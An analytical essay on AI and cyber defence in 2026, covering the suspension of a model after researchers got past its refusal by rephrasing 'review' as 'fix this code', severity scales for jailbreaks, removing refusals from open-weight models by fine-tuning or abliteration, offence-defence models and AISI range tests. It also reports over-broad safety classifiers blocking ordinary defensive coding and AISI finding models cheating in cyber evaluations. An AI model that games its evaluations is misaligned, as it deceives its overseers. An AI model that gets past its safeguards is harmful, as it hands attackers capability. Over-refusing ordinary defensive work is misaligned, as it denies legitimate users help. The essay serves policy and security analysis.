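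Vetting can establish who a customer is, but it doesn't guarantee what every employee will do, and a thief who steals a vetted user's login gets that user's extra abilities. Restricting access to vetted users also shuts out everyone else. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme of rewards for reporting flaws and founded the security company Luta Security, points out in Luta's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most of the organisations in greatest need of AI's help will never qualify for Mythos. A small hospital may be as exposed to ransomware as a large bank but much less likely to be on a list of trusted partners.

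### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order asked for a voluntary system in which developers would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the order. Relations were already poor. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models* reports that in February the Defense Secretary had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after talks over the military's use of Claude broke down.

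A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the suspension. Anthropic privately showed the report to Moussouris, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several more steps, some done by hand.

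Moussouris calls this ordinary defensive work, but Anthropic says Fable 5 identified a number of flaws and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The two descriptions are compatible, because testing a patch often requires code that triggers the flaw, and an attacker can use the same code as the start of an exploit.

On Friday, June 12, officials contacted Anthropic. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that the company had dismissed the government's concerns. But a source close to Anthropic said that officials had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had not refused to fix anything.

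Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

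Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology before Lutnick's order. In three earlier opinions, the department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. One of the rules that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but his order covered foreigners from every country. A company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

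#### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government's public case depends on its claim that the bypass released far more than Anthropic admits. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", and administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review by other agencies and argued that none was required.

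Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. If that is right, the method gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic also reports that the US government, AISI and others found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing before release.

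Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is the better supported. Moussouris read the report and agrees with Anthropic's account, and in these accounts neither Kessler nor the unnamed officials identified anything Fable 5 had done that weaker models couldn't do. When pressed on who had assessed the risk, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, and it chose to show Moussouris the report. The government may also have had unpublished evidence from the five other companies.

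Amazon's researchers got round a safeguard by rewording a request that Fable 5 had refused, and the model then did much the same work. This is a jailbreak under a broad definition, but it is weak evidence that attackers could use Fable 5 to do serious harm, because the work was easy and fell within the safety margin. The incident shows that safeguards can be bypassed, and Anthropic had never claimed otherwise. It gives little reason to doubt the claim that they stop most serious misuse.

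#### The models' return

More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so the order was taking the best tools from defenders while adversaries advanced. On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

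Other companies were affected too. On the same day, at the government's request, a developer that Mayer Brown doesn't name released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer was evidently OpenAI, which, according to Axios, had complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly 19 days offline. It had a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it wasn't clear which of these changes had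 persuaded officials. By September, Lutnick was telling Axios, "We trust Anthropic" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the executive order's nominally voluntary process. This gives companies a reason to strengthen their safeguards, but also to block anything that might embarrass them, whether or not it is dangerous.

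After the suspension, Anthropic and its partners drafted a severity scale to separate embarrassing jailbreaks from dangerous ones. It rates a cyber jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 whatever its other properties. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been severe, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

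Under this rule, the Amazon finding would also score 0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. The rule is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it ties the rating to what other developers release. Each time a model with poor safeguards catches up with Fable 5, jailbreaks of Fable 5 are rated less severe, even though they help an attacker as much as before.

### Refusals that hinder defenders

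Security workers complained about Fable 5's safeguards before the suspension. Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security start-up, told TechCrunch that asking the model to "write secure code" triggered them, and another researcher said on X that asking for a code review did the same. The Context (2026) relays both complaints and adds that users could receive answers from the weaker Opus 4.8 while believing they were using Fable 5. Anthropic lists secure coding as benign, so Suiche's example was an error even by the company's standards.

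Moussouris predicted in June that any attempt to block the behaviour in Amazon's report would make the model worse for defenders. A model can't fix a flaw without working out what is wrong, and a defender needs a test to check the fix. Anthropic then admitted that its new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris calls the result "friendly fire". She expects other American companies to adopt similarly sensitive safeguards so that the government doesn't single them out.

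It is harder to tell how much this hinders defenders, because the complaints are individual examples and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate. A blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's tests, could find the flaws in Amazon's report just as well. So defenders probably lose little on simple flaws and more on difficult ones, where Fable 5's extra ability matters.

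Defenders can also switch models, as Hugging Face did when Claude's safeguards blocked its investigation of a break-in. Moussouris and the open letter's signatories rightly argue that attackers have alternatives to Fable 5, but defenders can use many of them too. However, a hospital may need its lawyers' approval before it sends network logs to a new supplier, whereas a criminal can use any model that works. Even a short delay during an attack can add to the damage.

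Companies can reduce false alarms after release. Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology classifier, and Moussouris mentions a question about bee flatulence that reportedly set off its bioweapons filter. Over several weeks, Anthropic consulted outside experts and rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses. It argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary restriction, but false alarms in cybersecurity will probably be harder to reduce this way, because so many harmless requests are identical to harmful ones.

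### Models that nobody can withdraw

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 around the world on a Friday evening because every copy that customers used ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. By contrast, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer permanently loses the ability to monitor them, ban them, improve the safeguards or take the model back. Users can also bypass classifiers that run beside the model by running it without them.

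Refusal training remains, because it is part of the model's parameters, but the user can change those too. The developer trained the model on examples of refusals, and someone else can train it further on examples of compliance. Refusal training mostly discourages the model from using knowledge it still has, so the second round of training doesn't have to teach it how to attack a network. Another method, abliteration, edits the parameters directly to remove the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse.

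Often an attacker doesn't need to do any of this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of a Chinese model, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing working exploits and stated no malicious purpose. Its safeguards responded to signs of bad intent, which an attacker can easily leave out.

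CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, so the results show only how easily someone could misuse it through prompts. The model did better against prompt injection. None of 31 publicly available injections hijacked it, although CAISI's own automated attacks were more successful. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has good reason to keep its resistance to injection, but an attacker also has good reason to remove its refusals.

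Developers could try to make these models safer before release by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the models never learn it, or by training them in a way that makes their refusals harder to remove. Filtering seems better suited to biological weapons than to cyberattacks, because attacking software depends largely on understanding it, and a developer couldn't remove that skill without making the model a bad programmer. AISI thinks that a combination of measures could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

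### How far open-weight models trail

The lack of safeguards on open-weight models matters more because AISI's tests suggest these models are only months behind closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models.

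AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

These models are also cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as GLM-5.2, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

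The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and TechInformed confirms that it later released the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

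The difference was greater on the hardest part of writing exploits. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious result an exploit can achieve. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the gap may be explained by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

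These comparisons understate how useful open-weight models are to criminals. The institutes switched off the classifiers and other outside safeguards on the American models to measure the models' ability. A criminal who can't get past those safeguards can still get help from Kimi K3, which makes it more useful to him than a more capable American model. However, The Last Ones has no human defenders and was built with a path for the attacker to follow, so Kimi K3's one success suggests a danger mainly to small, poorly defended networks.

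The gap doesn't appear to have closed since the summer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The index differs from AISI's tests, so his estimate isn't evidence that the gap has widened either.

If open-weight models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, they would match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. GPT-6 Astra is one of the two models that took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, and it did so in every run it completed, according to Help Net Security. The projected dates could easily be wrong, because AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 came out only three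 months after that jump, so its weakness on difficult exploits is consistent with the usual lag.

AISI regards the lag as time to prepare, but defenders can use it fully only if they have access to the best closed models. If an organisation isn't a vetted partner and its harder requests go to an older model, it may be preparing with tools not much better than those attackers will soon be able to download.

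## Models of the balance between attack and defence

If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, attackers and defenders will increasingly use models of similar ability. Researchers have built simple models of conflict that help show which side gains when both get better tools.

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war, where scholars often express it as a ratio of costs. If an invader has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and the balance favours defence.

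### Whose attack, and on whom

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that cyberspace as a whole has no single balance between attack and defence, although many policymakers believe it favours attackers. One can only compare the two for a particular operation with particular goals and opponents, and the comparison should include what each side stands to gain as well as what it spends. Costs depend partly on how well an organisation manages complicated technology, and Slayton blames most failures of cyber defence on poor management.

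Her main example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. She estimates that it cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Most of the attackers' spending went on intelligence, because they had to know how Iranian engineers ran their centrifuges, and much of that knowledge wasn't stored on any computer. Copying files from an office network doesn't require such knowledge, so attackers can have the advantage against offices but not against machinery. Machinery still isn't safe, because a determined state may pay for an expensive attack, and both sides valued Iran's programme at much more than they spent.

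### When both sides improve

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that the balance can shift even if both sides increase their efforts equally. It gives the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. An invader can walk round half a wall, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful as half of one.

They apply the same reasoning to zero-days. Suppose that a defender's software has *N* flaws, that the attacker finds *A* of them and that the defenders find *D*. The defenders patch whatever they find, so the attacker can use only the flaws they missed. If each side's finds are random and independent, the attacker can expect to have

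*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws. When both sides find few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, and nearly everything the attacker finds is usable. When both find most of the flaws, the defenders have already patched most of the attacker's finds. Greater effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defenders later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

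To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds a share *a* of them. The attacker then has 1,000 × *a*(1 − *a*) usable flaws. At 10%, the attacker finds 100 flaws, of which the defenders have patched 10, leaving 90. At 50%, the attacker has 250 usable flaws. At 90%, the attacker finds 900 but can use only 90. As both sides' tools improve, the attacker's supply of usable flaws nearly triples and then falls back to its starting level.

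Ninety flaws may still be far more than the attacker needs. To leave him with only one on average, both sides would have to find 99.9% of all the flaws. Some attacks require several flaws in combination, which makes the defenders' task easier, but finding most flaws is clearly not enough to stop an attacker who needs only one.

### When systems don't install the patch

The simple model also assumes that a flaw disappears everywhere as soon as the defenders find it, which would require every system to install the patch at once. Suppose instead that half of all systems install each patch and that both sides find 90% of the flaws. The attacker knows 900. The defenders missed 90 of these, which work on every system. They wrote patches for the other 810, but a typical system lacks half of those patches, so the attacker can use another 405 flaws on it, or about 495 in total.

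If a share *i* of systems installs each patch, the formula becomes 1,000 × *a*(1 − *ia*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every system installs each patch | If 90% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 91 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 275 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 171 | 495 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 500 |

The attacker's supply peaks when *a* reaches 1/(2*i*). If no more than half of systems install each patch, the supply keeps growing until both sides have found every flaw, so better tools never start to favour defence. Installation can matter much more than discovery. If both sides have found 90% of flaws and half of systems install each patch, defenders who found every remaining flaw would reduce the attacker's supply only from 495 to 450. Raising installation to 90% instead would reduce it to 171.

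The same AI tools could therefore make a self-updating browser safer and a hospital with old equipment less safe. This supports Slayton's view that no single balance between attack and defence applies to both.

### Do both sides find the same flaws?

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the two sides find flaws independently. If each side finds half of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker has 250 usable ones under this assumption, ignoring delays in installing fixes. The attacker would have none if both sides found exactly the same flaws, and 500 if they found none in common.

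Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that attackers have probably not found the flaws that defenders find, so looking for flaws does little to reduce the number attackers can use. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that a 2017 RAND Corporation study, the most sophisticated they knew of, supports his claim but doesn't settle it. Even if Rescorla was right, the overlap between the flaws each side finds may grow as defenders find more. Defenders who find 5% of all flaws at random will have found about 5% of those an attacker knows, and that share rises to about 90% if they find 90% of all flaws.

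AI tools might also increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Human experts have different habits, but highly optimised programs may tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that greater overlap would favour defenders, and therefore consider the short-term effect of automation uncertain.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes two possible cases when defenders have better AI than attackers. If the flaws each side finds are partly random, an attacker whose weak model finds 1,000 may have one that the defenders missed, even if the defenders found a million. But if the stronger model finds every flaw the weaker one does and more, the attacker needs a model at least as good as the defenders'. Keeping the best models away from attackers would be much more valuable in the second case, because older models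 would find only flaws that the defenders already knew about.

### Does software run out of flaws?

Mozilla's hope of fixing every flaw depends on new ones not appearing too quickly. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave new flaws out of their simple model, but they too say defence can win decisively only if new flaws don't appear too quickly. Lohn expects AI to produce more software, and more complex software, for defenders to protect. If the number of flaws doubled while each side found the same share as before, the number available to attackers would double too.

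If a program is running out of flaws, its developers should eventually have fewer to fix. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, that monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They say it is unclear whether the pace will stay high or fall. Even a fall would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that few flaws were left or that current models had found all they could. A better test would be whether the next, stronger model found many more flaws in the same code.

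### The race to install a patch

A system is exposed from the time an attacker has a working exploit for one of its flaws until someone installs the patch. In another invented example, a software maker learns of a flaw and releases a patch 10 days later. Attackers study the patch and build an exploit 7 days after its release, on day 17. A hospital installs the patch 30 days after release, on day 40, so it is exposed for 23 days.

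Now suppose that AI lets the maker write the patch in one day and lets the attackers build the exploit in one day, while the hospital still takes 30 days to install it. The exploit exists from day 2 and the hospital is protected from day 31, so it is exposed for 29 days. AI has saved the maker nine days and the attackers only six, but the hospital is worse off. Against attackers who wait for the patch, the time the maker spends writing it doesn't matter:

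exposure = time to install the patch − time to build the exploit.

If the exploit takes longer to write than the patch takes to install, the system isn't exposed. Faster patch writing does help against attackers who had an exploit before the maker learned of the flaw. In the example, it would reduce the hospital's exposure to them from 40 days to 31, counting from the day the maker found out.

According to Lohn, AI can speed up many of the slow technical jobs that attackers and defenders do, such as finding flaws, working out how a program behaves without seeing its source code, and writing exploits or patches. It can do little to speed up jobs that computers already do quickly, such as copying files or encrypting a disk. He adds that organisations have historically taken much longer to install patches than software makers have taken to write them.

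Organisations are slow to install patches because systems may have to restart and because patches can do damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. Some flaws are in hardware and may have no easy patch. Lohn therefore thinks AI can help defenders more by testing patches than by writing them. AI could predict how an update will interact with an organisation's other software, or work through a backlog that a small team can't clear. If this cut the hospital's delay from 30 days to 7, its exposure to attackers who build an exploit in one day would fall from 29 days to 6.

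A September 2026 paper from the BIS concludes that frontier AI leaves the foundations of cyber resilience largely unchanged, but means that organisations need to carry out established practices much faster and more intensively.

### Why AI might favour attackers

Lohn reviewed nine common arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 claims about its general character, and considered how AI might affect each. He listed 44 possible effects and concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI will favour. Seven of the effects could favour either side. For example, AI could write more secure or less secure code. He calls his assessments preliminary, so the list is more useful for deciding what researchers should measure than for judging which side benefits more.

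Attackers are often said to need only one success, while defenders point out that an intruder has to get past every layer of protection. Both can be true. If a network has five layers and each independently stops half of the attacks that reach it, one attack has about a 3% chance of getting through, but an attacker who makes 100 separate attempts has about a 96% chance of at least one success. AI could make attempts cheaper, but it could also help defenders run more layers. With seven such layers, the attacker's chance over 100 attempts would be about 54%. Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker's methods and computers to the defenders.

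Errors usually do less harm to attackers than to defenders. *Tipping the Scales* argues that unreliable AI particularly favours attackers who don't mind collateral damage. A defender's agent may be able to shut down programs or wipe computers, and Lohn warns that an attacker could trick it into doing so against its owner's interests. But attackers who need to stay hidden must also be careful. In his essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Maschmeyer says that Hugging Face quickly detected OpenAI's agents because they took 17,600 actions in four days. This is good evidence that AI attackers can be noisy, but weaker evidence that noise will stop them, since the agents still breached the network. Noise may also matter less to a ransomware gang that works quickly than to a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year.

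Computing costs may become a more serious problem for defenders. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At July 2026 prices, that would cost roughly $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with models such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models they considered. *Tipping the Scales* argues that defenders may be unable to afford the strongest AI for everything they have to protect, while attackers can concentrate it on one part. At $5,000 a run, an attacker could pay for one run against a single system, while a firm would pay $5 million to test 1,000 different systems once and would have to test them again as they changed.

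Defenders are at less of a disadvantage where many organisations use the same software, because its maker can search the code once and protect them all. However, the maker may receive only a small part of the benefit, so Aldasoro and colleagues expect firms to spend too little on finding and disclosing flaws. They recommend coordinated scanning.

AI could also change when attacks are possible. *Tipping the Scales* says that sophisticated attacks have required months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which made them hard to coordinate with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A system that could carry out a whole attack without people would remove much of that delay. Faster preparation would matter to an army that has to time its attacks, but very little to a criminal who can strike at any time.

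In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues also expect attackers to gain more in the short term. They reviewed research and reported incidents and found that AI had affected attack more than defence, and that few defenders were using it to prioritise or fix flaws. Most of the evidence for attacks on software came from research, though, while attackers were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people. The review predates models such as Mythos Preview, so its reasons for expecting an early advantage for attackers are now more useful than its account of what attackers could do.

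### Why AI might favour defenders

Slayton points out that defenders have complete access to their own systems. Software makers can also look for errors before they release a program. A flaw fixed before release never exposes customers or requires them to install a patch, but this does not protect the old software that people already run.

Defenders can also redesign a system so that it has fewer flaws. Lohn suggests that AI could rewrite insecure code and increase the share of software that developers can mathematically prove secure. An organisation can also disconnect equipment or decline to offer a risky service, such as voting over the internet. These measures help even against a highly skilled attacker, but they cost money or make systems less convenient. AI may weaken defence, however, if companies use it to replace staff and manual controls that would have kept a service running after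 an attack.

An attacker who breaks into a network has to work in surroundings the owner controls. The owner can run a large AI model on all the available records, whereas the intruder must either use a model small enough to hide on the owner's computers or send data out and risk discovery. The owner can also slow the intruder down by requiring a person to approve large file transfers or disk encryption. Lohn notes that these advantages don't apply to an attacker who uses their own computers to search open-source code for flaws.

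Maschmeyer adds that defenders can exploit the weaknesses of an attacker's AI. They can set up false systems that waste its computing time, or plant prompt injections for it to read. These injections can work because an attacking agent has to read material that the defender controls, just as an email assistant has to read messages from strangers.

Small organisations might gain the most from AI defenders because they have so few human ones. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organisations could protect themselves about as well as today's best-defended companies, and might even become harder targets because they have less to protect. For now this is only a possibility. Maschmeyer instead expects the largest organisations to benefit most, because they have more data to train AI to detect intruders. Small firms would also need the money and authority to act on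 what the AI found.

Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Both Guo and colleagues and Aldasoro and colleagues favour early access for defenders. Its value depends on whether flaws can be found and patched, and the patches installed, before attackers have an equally good model. If the lead is six months and a software maker takes one month to find a flaw and two more to release a patch, its customers have three months to install it. Customers who take four months would be exposed for a month if attackers could build an exploit as soon as they got the model. They could be exposed for longer if attackers with weaker models could use the patch to locate the flaw.

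## Controlled tests of attack and defence skills

The value of a head start to defenders depends on how well AI models can break into networks and repair software. Testers measure attack skill mainly by giving a model short, separate tasks and comparing it with human experts, or by putting it in a simulated network and recording how far it gets. To measure repair skill, they usually give the model a flawed program and check whether its patch works.

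### Short tasks, measured in human hours

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program or computer. The model proves it broke in by reporting the text. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the UK's science ministry, reports that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that could require ten years' experience. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, according to the summary *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It took just over 10 minutes to solve one puzzle that had taken human experts hours.

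AISI also calculates a "time horizon" for each model. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon can usually do work that takes an expert two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 2.8 hours at the slower rate and nearly 6 hours at the faster one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering.

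Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest would take a human expert 12 hours, and both models completed those nearly every time. Only longer tasks could distinguish a horizon of 15 hours from one of 150.

The models did this well even though AISI limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep the results comparable with those of older models. ITPro reports that without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the best models appear to be improving. The doubling time of 4.7 months therefore applies to one set of tasks under one token limit.

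AISI also acknowledges that human time is an inexact guide to difficulty, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can distort scores if testers miss it. These problems cast doubt on the exact doubling time, but much less on whether attack skill is growing quickly, because the different methods and METR's separate data all indicate that it is.

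### A 32-step attack on a company network

A model that can do every short task may still be unable to carry out an attack, because it also has to decide what to do next, remember what it has learned and recover from mistakes. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described capture-the-flag tasks as unrealistic, too simple for advanced models and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks.

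In The Last Ones, the range that AISI has used most to compare models, experts arranged the 32 steps as a chain of computers, services and flaws. The model already has access to the network when it starts. It has to explore, use what it finds on one machine to reach the next, and finally take over the whole network. A run counts as complete only if the model reaches the end, though AISI also reports the average number of steps completed.

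Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, according to gentic.news. In May AISI reported that a newer build of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* quotes AISI as saying that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases".

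That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it. If two equally good builds completed nine of 20 runs between them, chance alone would produce a three-six split or a more uneven one over a third of the time. Completion rates also make small differences in skill look large. If every step were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need a 96.3% chance of success per step to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%.

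GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities*, from the start of May, reports that the model did so in 2 of 10 runs, while Help Net Security reported 3 of 10 two weeks later. With so few runs, the difference is too small to affect conclusions about the model's capability.

By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The range was therefore becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models, like the short tasks before it.

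Scores on the range also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the limit on its short tasks, and its charts show that models kept making progress as the budget grew. AISI ran some older models only five times at the full budget, so their averages are less certain than those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which it ran ten times.

### The industrial-control range

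AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or power station. Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the office computers that lead to the machinery, so its failure showed very little about how well it could attack the machinery itself. Help Net Security reports that the newer build completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and was the first model to do so. GPT-5.5 did not complete it.

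Cooling Tower suggests that models can now do the technical part of an attack like Stuxnet. It doesn't show that they can do the spying that comes first, because a model in a simulation can only use information that the designers put there. This limits how far the result challenges Slayton's argument that intelligence about the plant was the costly part of Stuxnet.

### What happens when nobody is watching

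In its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI said its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model could scan every machine or guess thousands of passwords without anyone noticing or locking it out.

This matters more in a long attack, because each step gives defenders another chance to spot the intruder. If a security team had a 2% chance of noticing each of 32 steps, and the steps were independent, it would notice at least one in about 48% of complete attacks. At 10% per step, that rises to about 97%. Someone would still have to respond in time, and many small companies have nobody on duty at night. But a model that finishes 6 of 10 runs in an undefended network might finish far fewer against a competent team.

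A model might also work more quietly if defenders could catch it. We can't infer from these runs how well it would do so, because with no defenders in the tests it had no reason to try.

### Zero Energy and the NCSC's warning

On December 1, 2026, Peter Haigh published NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It was based on AISI's test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a harder range that addressed some of these complaints. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts this range, which has no planted route for an attacker, with The Last Ones, which simulated a small, weakly defended company.

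AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. According to Help Net Security, the simulated company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate groups, each with its own accounts and permissions. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software on the computers looks for malicious activity. This software makes the range more realistic than those AISI described in July, which had no defensive tools.

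The models had a machine connected to the network but no login for the company's systems. AISI told them only to obtain the stored password data of the research group's main administrator account. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this kind of behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

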